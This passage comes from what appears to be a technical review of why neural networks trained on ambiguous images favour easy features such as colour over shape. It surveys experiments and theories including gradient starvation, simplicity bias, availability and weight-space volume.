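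The exact crossing point might well move with a larger training set, since only about 67 of the 256 training strings would put the features in conflict. The easy feature's early lead can also be reversed. In runs with the easy feature at 0.65, a decoder could read it with about 75 per cent accuracy before training, while XOR was at chance. The network picked up the easy feature first, then relied on it less as it learned XOR. Why a somewhat better easy feature should prevent this reversal is a question for the theory of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label.

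### Whether a readable feature is a used one

The binary experiment measured what determines the network's answers, but the Trifeature experiments did not. They used a decoder, which detects what information is present in a layer, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. No one tested how these networks label a red trapezoid.

The binary strings offer a partial check, since Hermann and Lampinen measured there both what a decoder could read and what the network used. The decoder could read the easy feature fairly accurately even when it had no relation to the label, but could read XOR reliably only when the network was using it. If colour in images behaves like the easy feature, its high decodability after training is very weak evidence that the network relies on it, because it was perfectly decodable before training as well. The fall in shape's decodability is better evidence. Shape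 became more decodable in networks that had to classify by it, so a network in which it became less decodable was probably not relying on it much.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), gives more reason for caution. They trained networks to compute several features at once, each with its own output, so that every feature played the same role in the task. They then measured how much of the variation in the networks' activations each feature explained. In one case the features were a single binary digit and the parity of four others, which extends XOR to four digits. The network computed both perfectly, but the single digit explained far more of the variation. Training on parity first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

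With images, the order could reverse. Convolutional networks without residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) represented colour most strongly, while ResNets, which have them, represented shape most strongly, although both kinds learned colour fastest. Explained variation differs from decodability, so this does not overturn the 2020 result for ResNet-50. But all of these networks output both colour and shape correctly, and the strength of a feature in the activations did not reliably indicate how much it contributed to the answers.

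Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured the answers directly, using images with a coloured circle and a coloured square. They set how well each object's colour predicted the label and varied the objects' sizes. When both colours had a predictivity of 0.9, ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object. When one object was four times the size of the other, the network over-relied on the larger one even though it was less predictive. Both features are colours, so the experiment doesn't test colour against shape. It does show that the trade-off in the XOR experiment also occurs in images, and that a feature can be easier because it covers more pixels, even if it is no simpler in kind.

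### Networks that fail to learn shape

Jarvers and Neumann (2024) tested colour against shape directly in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*. They drew four sets of simple pictures, each with two classes. In the first set, one class was horizontal rectangles in red or blue, and the other was vertical rectangles in green or magenta. The other three sets replaced the rectangles with the letters L and T, the colours with stripes slanting one way or the other, or both.

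The colour rule is harder than it had to be. In the first class, exactly one of a pixel's red and blue values is high, and in the second, both are high or neither is. This is XOR again, so no weighted sum of the pixel's colour values separates the classes.

Jarvers and Neumann tested each trained network in three ways. One test used plain grey shapes, another used squares with the right colours or stripes, and the conflict test swapped the colours or stripes between the classes. They scored the conflict test by shape, so a network that always went by colour would get zero. They repeated the training ten times with different random weights.

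Four widely used networks, two convolutional (VGG-19 and ResNet-50) and two transformers (ViT-B-16 and Swin-T), gave almost the same result on every collection. They classified the coloured or striped squares almost perfectly, performed at chance on the grey shapes and scored close to zero on the conflict test. These results support the thneeb claim much more strongly than decoder results can. Even when colour was an XOR problem, the networks did not use shape. Stripes also beat shape, whereas shape had beaten texture in Trifeature. Both the textures and the measure differ, so it is hard to say which explains the reversal.

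To test whether the networks could have learned shape at all, Jarvers and Neumann then trained new ones on the grey pictures, in which only shape distinguished the classes. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

| Network, trained on grey shapes only | Rectangles | L or T |
|---|---|---|
| Three small convolutional networks | near 100% | near 100% |
| VGG-19 | 98.2% | 84% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.5% | failed to learn |
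| Small fully connected network | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| Three transformers | 50% | 50% |

The transformers learned nothing when colour was removed, so it is misleading to say that they preferred it. Colour was also the only good option for the fully connected network, which could get little more than half of the shapes right. Only the networks at the top of the table used colour even though they could have learned shape well.

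ViT-B-16 and Swin-T could still learn the grey pictures when they were first trained on ImageNet and only their last layer was then adjusted to the new task. The architecture can evidently represent the necessary shape information, but training from random weights on a few thousand plain pictures does not teach it to. Jarvers and Neumann found the same failure with more varied shapes and other training settings. They leave open whether transformers have a general weakness with shape or whether such sparse pictures are an unusually bad way to teach it.

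For the small convolutional network, which could learn shape and did not, they looked for the cause in the gradients. For each pair of images they calculated

K(x_i, x_j) = (1/C) Σ_c ∇f_c(x_i) · ∇f_c(x_j),

where f_c is the network's output for class c, C is the number of classes and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. A large value means that a training step that changes the output for one image changes it in a similar way for the other. The full table of values is called the neural tangent kernel. In networks trained on colour alone, the images fell into groups with similar gradients, and the groups matched the classes well. In networks trained on shape alone they matched poorly.

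Gradient descent averages the steps from many images, so similar steps add up and dissimilar ones partly cancel. Jarvers and Neumann illustrate this with two filters. One starts out slightly sensitive to red, and every red rectangle pushes it in the same direction. The other starts out slightly sensitive to vertical edges. Every rectangle has two vertical edges, whatever its class, and how it pushes the filter depends on the rectangle's colour and the grey of the background. The red filter quickly becomes a better colour detector, while the edge filter improves more slowly.

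A network altered by Jarvers and Neumann supports this account. They made neighbouring positions within a layer compete for activation, which left fewer units active and broke up the groups of similar gradients. After training on coloured rectangles, the network got 86.5 per cent of the grey ones right, and 68.6 per cent in the conflict test. With stripes it showed no comparable preference for shape, and it was less accurate on the striped letters than the ordinary version (96.1 per cent against 100). They conclude that competition made colour and texture harder to learn but did not make shape easier.

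### People and networks with the same new objects

The claim that people go by shape rests mainly on experiments in which somebody names a single object. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, instead trained adults much as one trains a network. Their pictures showed figures made of 30 to 55 coloured patches, arranged in five straight segments. The figures belonged to five categories, and every picture had two features that identified its category. One was shape, meaning the arrangement of the segments. The other was the position of a single coloured patch in one experiment, the colour of one segment in another, and the average size of the patches in a third.

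Each experiment had 25 participants. They saw 300 training pictures for a second each, guessed the category and learned whether they were right. Between blocks they took tests that included conflict pictures and pictures with only one of the two features. The network, a ResNet-50 that had already trained on ImageNet, learned from 2,000 pictures and took the same tests. (Networks trained from scratch showed the same pattern.)

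In these three experiments, people relied on shape. When only the other feature was present, they scored between 20 and 24 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The network learned something about shape but favoured the other feature whenever the two conflicted.

Malhotra and colleagues then made shape the less reliable predictor by scattering the segments in a fifth of the training pictures, while the other feature remained perfectly reliable. People kept using shape and scored at chance without it, but the network switched almost entirely to the other feature. Training the network beforehand on stylised photographs, which make networks rely more on shape, did not prevent the switch, even when only the last of its 50 layers could still change. These results suggest that a network keeps its shape bias only as long as the training data favour it, and that people's bias is much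 harder to change.

Participants may have ignored some features because they were hard to learn, and not only out of stubbornness. In a further experiment, the figures had no consistent shape to distract them. Those who could use the colour of the whole figure scored 98.7 per cent, and those who had to use patch size scored 52.4 per cent. People remained at chance when they had to use the colour of one segment or the position of one patch, while the network learned all four features. New participants did no better on the two hardest features when they were told exactly what to look for and given three seconds instead of one. Malhotra and colleagues suspect the limits of memory, because finding the telling segment requires holding five colours in mind and comparing them across many pictures. Like the transformers with the grey rectangles, these participants were not choosing between two features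 they could have learned equally well.

In a fourth experiment, the closest match to the thneebs, shape and the colour of the whole figure both predicted the category perfectly. Of 25 people, 12 relied on shape and 13 on colour. When shape became less reliable, 7 relied on shape and 18 on colour. Individuals nearly always used only one of the two features. The network relied on colour, and its accuracy on shape alone was at chance.

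This is some evidence against Cotra's expectation that her readers would pick the object with the thneeb's shape, but it does not refute it. Only 25 people took part, and the shapes were unfamiliar arrangements of bars shown in four orientations, which makes them harder to recognise than a toy on a table. The participants were also sorting pictures by trial and error, whereas children show their preference for shape most clearly when they hear a name, and adults may do the same. Still, people evidently do not all choose shape when the colour is plain and the shape is hard to recognise.

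The claim about networks has held up better. Networks trained on simple images did rely on colour, in both their answers and their activations. But they also relied more on stripes, patch size and the position of a single patch than on shape, so colour seems to be one of several features they use over shape, with the Trifeature textures as the main exception.

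## 2020 to 2024: why training stops once the easy feature works

Some of the networks that relied on colour could have learned shape well, and shape predicted every training label. The usual explanation for why they did not learn it is that gradient descent changes the weights a lot while a network's answers are poor and very little once they are good. If colour makes the answers good early in training, later steps do little to move the network towards shape.

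### The remaining error

Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and the network outputs one number, f, whose sign is its answer. The product yf is positive when the answer is right, and it grows as the network becomes more confident. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on one example is

loss = log(1 + e^(−yf)).

Gradient descent moves each weight w in proportion to

−d(loss)/dw = r × d(yf)/dw, where r = 1 / (1 + e^(yf)).

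Here r, the remaining error, is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. It multiplies the update of every weight, whichever feature that weight responds to. An undecided network has r = 0.5, but when yf reaches 5, r is about 0.007 and the updates are about 75 times smaller than at the start.

An invented example shows what this does to a weaker feature. Colour enters a linear model as 3y and shape as y, so both always match the label but colour's signal is three times as strong. The model has one weight for each, and

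yf = 3w_colour + w_shape.

Each step raises the colour weight three times as much as the shape weight. The colour weight also multiplies an input three times as large, so colour's contribution to the output grows nine times as fast. If both weights start at zero, the contributions stay at 9 to 1 throughout. The last column of the table shows what shape's contribution would have been after the same amount of training if colour had been absent, assuming very small steps.

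| Output yf | Remaining error r | From colour | From shape | Shape trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

At first, colour's presence makes little difference to shape. By the last row, shape has reached less than a fifth of the value it would have reached alone, because learning colour has removed the error that drives learning of both features. In a conflict test, this model would give colour's answer, with an output of 4.5 − 0.5 = 4.

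The 9 to 1 ratio comes from the strengths of the two signals, and any loss that depends only on yf would produce it. Shape's contribution stays small because the error shrinks. Training never fully stops under cross-entropy, because r never reaches zero, but in this example further training would not change the ratio.

### What extra layers do

A network with two layers multiplies weights together. In the simplest linear version, a product of two equal factors replaces each weight in the example. The update of one factor is then proportional to the other factor, so a product grows in proportion to its current size, much as money does at compound interest. Colour's product grows at three times the rate of shape's. If both start at 0.01, then at every moment

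shape's product / 0.01 = (colour's product / 0.01)^(1/3).

When colour's contribution reaches 5, its product is 1.67, which is 167 times its starting value. Shape's product has grown only by the cube root of 167, about 5.5 times, and contributes 0.055. Colour's contribution is now roughly 91 times shape's. With three layers and the same starting products, the same calculation gives about 190 times.

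Depth therefore strengthens the preference if the weights start small. If both products in the two-layer model start at 1 instead of 0.01, colour leads by only about 4 to 1 when its contribution reaches 5, because neither product has grown much.

The update rule also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral descent, a simplified relative of the Muon optimiser, in two-layer linear networks with a squared-error loss. Under gradient descent from small weights, the network learns the components of the task one at a time, strongest first. Under spectral descent it learns them all at the same speed, so the weaker ones finish first because they have less far to go. The head start in the invented example therefore comes partly from gradient descent, and another optimiser might not produce it.

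### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned it into a more general theory. They study very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their weights during training. A feature in this theory is a mathematical direction, with a strength s and a response z, which measures how much of the network's correct output comes through that direction. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

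dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0,

where the star marks the end of training. In words, making feature 1 stronger leaves the network with less of feature 2. They prove that this happens in a two-class problem with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights, when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and some examples carry both. The proof covers two features with a small overlap.

In a demonstration with points on a plane, a network of 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. The experimenters then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes with a narrow margin. A network trained on the shifted points used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

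Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every position right by reading the arrows, and it then has no reason to learn chess, although the book contains plenty of information about how to play. They think the problem is that learning stops there, not that the network learns the arrows.

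If starvation is the cause, weakening it should let the network learn the other feature too. Their method, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, (λ/2)f². They tested it on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and each digit is red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80 or 90 per cent of the training images but in only 10 per cent of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7 per cent with ordinary training and 68.4 per cent with spectral decoupling. Both networks followed colour when it was the only feature in the images. The network trained with spectral decoupling therefore still used colour, but also used the digit's shape, as the theory predicts.

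The low score for ordinary training is weaker evidence of starvation than it seems. A quarter of the images in the data set were deliberately mislabelled, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75 per cent of labels, and colour was the better predictor in training. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned the method using the test environment, and they caution that the results show only that the method can control which features a network learns.

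### Simplicity as a number of straight pieces

In theory, strong features win, but calling a feature strong or easy because networks end up using it would be circular. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define simplicity without reference to which features networks use. They define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that uses only that feature and classifies as accurately as the feature allows.

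Each feature in the synthetic data sets is a single number. In a linear feature, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one cut separates them. In a slab feature, the classes alternate in bands along the line. A five-slab feature has five bands and requires four cuts, and a seven-slab feature requires six. One data set had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. Another had one five-slab feature and 49 seven-slab features. Every feature predicted the label perfectly.

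To find which features a trained network used, the experimenters randomised one feature, or a group of features, at a time. They replaced the feature's value in each test example with its value from another example and left everything else unchanged. A network that relies entirely on the randomised feature drops to 50 per cent accuracy, while one that doesn't use it is as accurate as before.

Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the simplest feature. Randomising that feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising all the others at once changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. This held even with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. When the experimenters removed the simple feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks learned the slabs and reached 100 per cent accuracy. Jarvers and Neumann's transformers had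 failed this kind of control.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ_j v_j ReLU(Σ_i w_ij x_i),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has k hidden units and d inputs. Input 1 is linear, input 2 is a three-slab feature, and the rest are noise. The values v_j stay fixed and the weights w_ij start small and random. After a few steps on large batches, with high probability,

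|w_1j| ≈ 2/√k, while |w_2j| is at most of order 1/(√(dk) log d).

The weight on the linear input is therefore larger by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 inputs, this factor is about 100. The slab weights hardly move from their starting values.

In the three-slab feature, one class has the value 0 and the other has −1 or 1. Examples at −1 and 1 push a weight on this input in opposite directions, and the pushes nearly cancel. The linear input is easier to learn because every example pushes its weight in the same direction. The proof also uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), which is exactly zero once an answer is right by a margin of 1, so here the easy feature can stop training. The result holds even if the two classes are much closer together on the linear input than on the slab, so a network can favour a simple feature that doesn't have the stronger signal.

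Shah and colleagues built test images by stacking two small pictures. In one class, a handwritten 0 from MNIST sat above a photograph of a car from CIFAR-10, and in the other a handwritten 1 sat above a truck. Four well-known architectures (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) classified the images by the digit and made no use of the photograph, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. The two halves were not quite equally reliable, since a network can identify the digits almost without error but the vehicles only about 95 per cent of the time. Even so, a network that combined them would at least have become less confident when the two halves indicated different classes, and these networks did not.

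Two standard remedies failed on these data sets. Averaging the answers of several independently trained networks gave a result that still depended on the simple feature, because every network relied on it. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered slightly to fool it, led the networks to combine several simple features where these existed. This made them somewhat more robust, but they still did not respond to the complex features.

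### The end point of very long training

A theorem about the first few steps of training doesn't rule out that the network slowly learns the other features later. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, studied where training ends up if it continues indefinitely. In their data, a single cut on one input separates the classes, and there can be any number of other inputs on which no single cut does. The inputs are independent of one another given the label. Their analysis covers many more data sets than the proof by Shah and colleagues, although it assumes an infinitely wide hidden layer.

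If the weights start small enough for the hidden units to change substantially, and if training converges at all, then under some technical conditions it converges to a network that depends only on the linear input, x₁. In the limit, there are just two kinds of hidden unit, and the output is proportional to

ReLU(γx₁ + 1) − ReLU(1 − γx₁),

with γ the distance of the nearest examples from the cut. None of the other inputs appears in the formula, however well they predict the label.

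This explanation differs somewhat from the starvation account, in which the network doesn't learn to use shape because the signal fades too soon, so longer training might help. Here, training converges to the single-feature network. Among all networks with the same total weight size, this one has the highest confidence in its least confident answer, which makes it the maximum-margin solution. Shah and colleagues had argued that a large-margin network should use every feature. The two claims are compatible because Shah and colleagues measured the margin as the distance between inputs and the decision boundary. As Pezeshki and colleagues point out, a network can have the largest possible margin in its hidden layer and a small one in input space.

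Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for networks whose starting weights are large and barely change, but only for one special data set, in which the linear input is at least seven times as large as the others. As in the two-layer example, larger starting weights seem to make the preference harder to guarantee.

They also looked for the effect in photographs. They froze a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained a small network with one hidden layer on its 2,048 activations. They then looked for a few directions in these activations that determined the small network's answers. The Imagenette data set contains ten ImageNet categories, and Waterbirds shows water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. The table gives accuracy before and after shuffling different parts of the activations among the images.

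| Data set | Directions singled out | Before shuffling | All other directions shuffled | Singled-out directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Digits and vehicles | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

The first network's two-class answer depended on one direction, which is not very surprising. A separate network could classify well from the remaining directions, which is more telling because it means the first network did not use some useful information. The experiment does not show what any of these directions represent. They might correspond to background, colour or shape, or to a mixture with no everyday name.

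### Availability

Networks preferred a large coloured circle to a small coloured square, and counting straight pieces cannot explain this because the two features differed only in size. In that paper, Hermann and colleagues treat availability as a broader property with at least two components. Amplification is the size of a feature's signal in the input, which increases, for instance, when the feature covers more pixels. Nesting is the number of nonlinear layers a network must undo to recover the feature.

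The study used artificial data to vary availability separately from predictivity. The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would make some use of both. The study therefore defined shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the more available feature minus the statistically optimal classifier's reliance on it. The core feature was right 90 per cent of the time. When the other feature was right 85 per cent of the time but was amplified 64 times as much, networks relied on it too heavily, and deeper networks did so more. Networks with nonlinear hidden units were more biased than linear ones.

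Their theory for wide two-layer ReLU networks gives a simple rule for the exchange between the two properties. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where a is a feature's amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 0.8 to μ = 0.84. By this rule, a feature that is right 80 per cent of the time overtakes one that is right 90 per cent of the time if its signal is more than about 1.5 times as large. That number should not be taken too literally. The derivation assumes almost no variation within each class and replaces the ReLU calculation with a quadratic approximation, and the difference between the features first shows up in a ninth derivative.

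The same paper proves that linear networks have no availability bias. This is compatible with the 9 to 1 split in the invented example because the proof measures bias by how much rescaling one feature would change the form of the learned function. A linear network can learn only one function from these data, up to its overall size, so by this measure neither feature matters more than the other. But that function is proportional to a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the features before scaling. With equal predictivity and amplifications of 3 and 1, colour again outweighs shape by 9 to 1.

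The experiments are also compatible with the example. Each feature in the experiments was wrong at least 10 per cent of the time, so a linear model had a single best combination of weights, which it would approach with long training whatever the scales. In the example, colour and shape are never wrong, so no finite set of weights is best, and the imbalance from the start of training remains.

Availability also mattered in more realistic pictures. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the network relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the type of bird. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, made the network more accurate on birds against the wrong background. This suggests that the network relies on backgrounds partly because of how much of the picture they fill.

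### When the easy feature is sometimes wrong

In a perfectly ambiguous training set, the easy feature can remove all of the error. But networks can rely on the easy feature alone even when it is sometimes wrong. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with a linear feature that was right 95 per cent of the time and slab features that were always right. The networks relied only on the linear feature and got about 95 per cent on new examples. One would expect them to learn the better feature eventually, because r stays high for the examples that the linear feature gets wrong. A search over batch sizes, step sizes and other settings did not change the result, although the same networks reached 100 per cent when they trained on the slabs alone.

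The networks got between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of the training examples right, more than the linear feature allows. They were not using the slabs, so they had presumably memorised most of the exceptions one by one. The remaining error had led them to learn more, but what they learned did not help on new data.

Memorisation may also explain why Hermann and Lampinen's network used XOR when the easy feature was right 65 per cent of the time but not when it was right 80 per cent of the time. The easy feature gets about 90 of the 256 training strings wrong in the first case and about 51 in the second. A network can plausibly memorise 51 strings more easily than 90, though this is a guess.

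Other networks do switch from the easy feature to the harder one. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, report that a network trained on Colored MNIST learned colour quickly and later came to rely mainly on the digit. Adding random noise to the pixels strengthened the reliance on colour, and training on smaller batches weakened it. They explain the effect of batch size with a model in which training examples compete to strengthen one of two parts of the network, and prove that full-batch gradient descent favours the shortcut while small batches favour the core feature.

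That proof assumes that the network has already formed separate parts for the two features, which is much of what needs explaining. It also requires a core feature that is correct for every possible input. In the thneeb example, someone would first have to decide whether a blue object of the same shape counts as a thneeb.

A different approach gives a condition for the switch. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

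L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A complex rule becomes cheaper than a simple one when

N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

If the simple rule is right 90 per cent of the time, encoding the labels with it takes about 0.47 bits per label. If the complex rule is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. On this view, the networks of Shah and colleagues would have moved to the slabs given enough data. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on a version of Colored MNIST changed features in the order the theory predicts.

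If both rules are always right, the denominator is zero, and even a million more red thneebs would not make shape, the more complex rule, compress the data better than colour. The theory describes an ideal compressor but does not explain how gradient descent would come to behave like one.

More data may also leave a preference in place when the exceptions are rare. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks on data that fall into clusters, most of which follow the shortcut. In the simplest case, the fully trained network gives cluster k a weight of

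π_k m / (V + π_k m²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its centre from zero and V the average variance within clusters. If V is zero, the shares cancel and every cluster counts equally. Now take two clusters with 95 and 5 per cent of the data, and set m = 1 and V = 0.5. The weights are 0.66 and 0.09, so the common cluster counts about seven times as much, even though training has finished.

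Lim and colleagues find that this imbalance can persist even when a penalty such as spectral decoupling controls the margin. They conclude that a bias towards maximum-margin solutions cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning. Their result is also hard to explain by training stopping too soon, because it describes the best linear function for the whole distribution.

### How far slabs resemble shapes

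The proofs depend on features that experimenters can write down, and no such list exists for the images. Shah and colleagues measured the simplicity of slabs by counting straight pieces, but they treated the handwritten digits as the simple feature by analogy. Morwani and colleagues remark that simplicity in data sets of this kind is a matter of intuition. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise notes that earlier measures of simplicity bias rely on carefully controlled data.

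Where the count is available, it does not always predict which feature a network will use. Jarvers and Neumann's networks classified by colour even when that meant solving an XOR problem, probably because every coloured pixel carried the same information. The slab inputs don't repeat information this way, because each slab feature is a single number.

Slabs also understate how much a network can learn from a complex feature early in training. The pushes from a three-slab feature cancel almost exactly, whereas a decoder could identify shape from an untrained network well above chance. A network may therefore learn something about shape before colour removes the error. How much it learns will depend on the architecture, the starting weights and the pictures. None of the theorems covers a deep convolutional network learning from pixels.

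Features may not have a single ranking from easy to hard. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained ten kinds of model to distinguish pairs of categories in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The models agreed only partly on which pairs were hard. The distance between the average images of two categories explained almost none of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.058), and for many pairs a greater distance went with lower accuracy. Other measures of the data might do better than this crude one, but any measure based only on the data would rank the pairs the same way for all ten models, so it could not explain their disagreements.

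## 2021 to 2024: how many networks follow each rule

Theories of gradient descent explain the preference for colour by how training changes a network's weights. In October 2021, Scimeca and colleagues offered an explanation that depends much less on the training process. Many possible settings of the weights fit an ambiguous training set. If most of those settings follow colour, even choosing one at random would usually produce a network that follows colour.

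### A card-sorting test for networks

They named their design after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Clinicians use the test to see how readily people can switch sorting rules, and difficulty with it can indicate a problem in the frontal lobes. The networks never have to switch rules, but their inputs, like the cards, have several properties, any of which could be the basis for sorting.

The images came from DSprites, which shows simple figures on a black background in every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 1,024 positions. Scimeca and colleagues added four colours, which brought the total to almost three million images. They then chose three values each of colour, shape, size and orientation, and let position vary at random. That gives 81 combinations instead of the nine in the three-by-three grid. The training set contained only the three on the diagonal, where all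 four features gave the same label. There are 3^78, or about 10^37, ways to label the other 78 combinations.

After training, they scored each network on all 81 combinations, once for each feature:

acc_k(f) = (1/L^K) Σ Pr[ f(X) = i_k ],

where K is the number of features, L the number of values each one takes, and i_k the value of feature k in image X. The sum runs over all L^K combinations. As in the smaller grid, a network that follows colour perfectly scores 1 on colour and 1/L, here 33.3 per cent, on each of the other features.

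A fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a small vision transformer were each trained ten times from different random weights. All three kinds scored close to 100 per cent on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33.3 per cent on every other feature, while ResNet20 also responded somewhat to size, less to shape and least to orientation. The transformer was trained with SGD and the other two with Adam, a popular variant, so the preference for colour does not depend on one particular update rule. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks preferred size, and the order of the remaining features stayed the same.

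A second set of experiments used UTKFace, a collection of 33,488 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Each feature had two values, so a network that ignored a feature would score 50 per cent on it. The networks followed ethnicity most, then gender, then age, but none of them closely. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that a further, unlabelled feature helped the networks classify the diagonal images perfectly. A network could also do this by combining the three known features. If it took a majority vote among them, it would be right on every diagonal image and score 75 per cent on each feature. Scimeca and colleagues also conclude that networks favour skin colour. This is plausible, but the labels record ethnicity, and the experiment did not separate skin colour from other differences between the faces.

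### Searching among the weights

The set of weight settings that give zero loss on the diagonal images contains every perfect colour network and every perfect shape network, with no overlap between the two. Measuring each rule's share of this set directly is very hard in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, so Scimeca and colleagues tried several indirect tests on ResNet20. Because ordinary training would nearly always have produced a colour network, they obtained networks that followed another feature by training on all the combinations, labelled by that feature alone.

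In the first test, they added random numbers to a trained network's weights, retrained it on the ambiguous images for 50 passes through the data, and checked which feature it now used. They repeated this with larger disturbances. Colour networks went back to colour even after very large ones. Networks that had followed shape, size or orientation drifted towards colour as the disturbance grew. Of these three features, shape lasted longest, then size, then orientation. With faces, the order was ethnicity, gender, age, although the retrained networks did not clearly settle on any feature.

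This test measures where gradient descent goes from a given starting point, so it cannot separate the number of colour networks from the effect of training. After a large enough disturbance, a network is much like one with random weights, and the first experiment had already shown that such networks learn colour. Distance is also not the same as volume. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a ball with a 1 per cent larger radius has about 21,000 times the volume, and the region belonging to a rule need not be shaped like a ball.

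For the second test, they joined two trained networks by a curve through the space of weights:

θ(t) = (1 − t)² θ_colour + 2t(1 − t) θ_mid + t² θ_orientation.

The curve runs from the colour network at t = 0 to the orientation network at t = 1. The researchers adjusted its middle point, θ_mid, until every network along the curve fitted the diagonal images almost perfectly. Most of the curve consisted of colour networks, and the switch to orientation happened quickly, near t = 1. On the curve between an ethnicity network and a gender network, ethnicity networks made up the longer part.

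The curve shows that a network can change from one rule to the other in small steps without a noticeable rise in training loss. It is weaker evidence about how many networks follow each rule, because it passes through a tiny part of the space and an optimiser set the position of its middle.

The loss was also flatter around colour networks than around orientation networks, so small random changes to the weights raised it less. If flat regions are wide, this fits the claim that there are more colour networks. For faces, however, the loss curved most steeply around gender networks, even though networks used age least.

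### From simple rules to common ones

Scimeca and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, to explain why colour networks are so common. No procedure can compute this length in general, so they instead looked for the narrowest ResNet20 that could learn each feature with less than 1 per cent error on the training images.

| Feature | Parameters in the smallest successful network | Rank in ResNet20's preference | Rank in the disturbance test |
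|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The link to abundance comes from earlier work on networks with random weights. If p(f) is the probability that random weights implement the rule f, and K(f) is the complexity of that rule, then

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b do not depend on the rule and a is positive. Suppose that a = 1 and the shape rule takes 20 more bits to describe than the colour rule. The bound for shape is then lower by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Discarding the random networks that fail to fit the training set raises the probability of all the remaining rules by the same factor, so the ratio between colour and shape does not change.

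The bound only limits how common a rule can be. If it is 1 in 10 for the colour rule and 1 in 10 million for the shape rule, random weights could still produce the colour rule once in a billion draws and the shape rule once in 10 million, which would make shape more common. The argument therefore works only if simple rules come reasonably close to their bounds. The bound also applies to one complete rule at a time, whereas the experiments count a network as a shape network even if it gets some images wrong. How common shape networks are therefore depends on how many of these slightly different rules there are and how often each occurs.

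The number of parameters is a rough substitute for complexity. Learning shape took 16,400 more parameters than learning colour. At one bit per parameter, with a = 1, the bound for shape would be lower by a factor of about 10^4,937, and nobody would expect a trained network to respond to shape, yet ResNet20 did so a little. The counts may rank the features correctly, but they cannot be used directly in the formula. They also depend on training, because a smaller network might be able to represent shape even if gradient descent fails to find the weights. Similarly, Jarvers and Neumann's transformers failed to learn grey shapes, although the same architecture could classify them after training on photographs.

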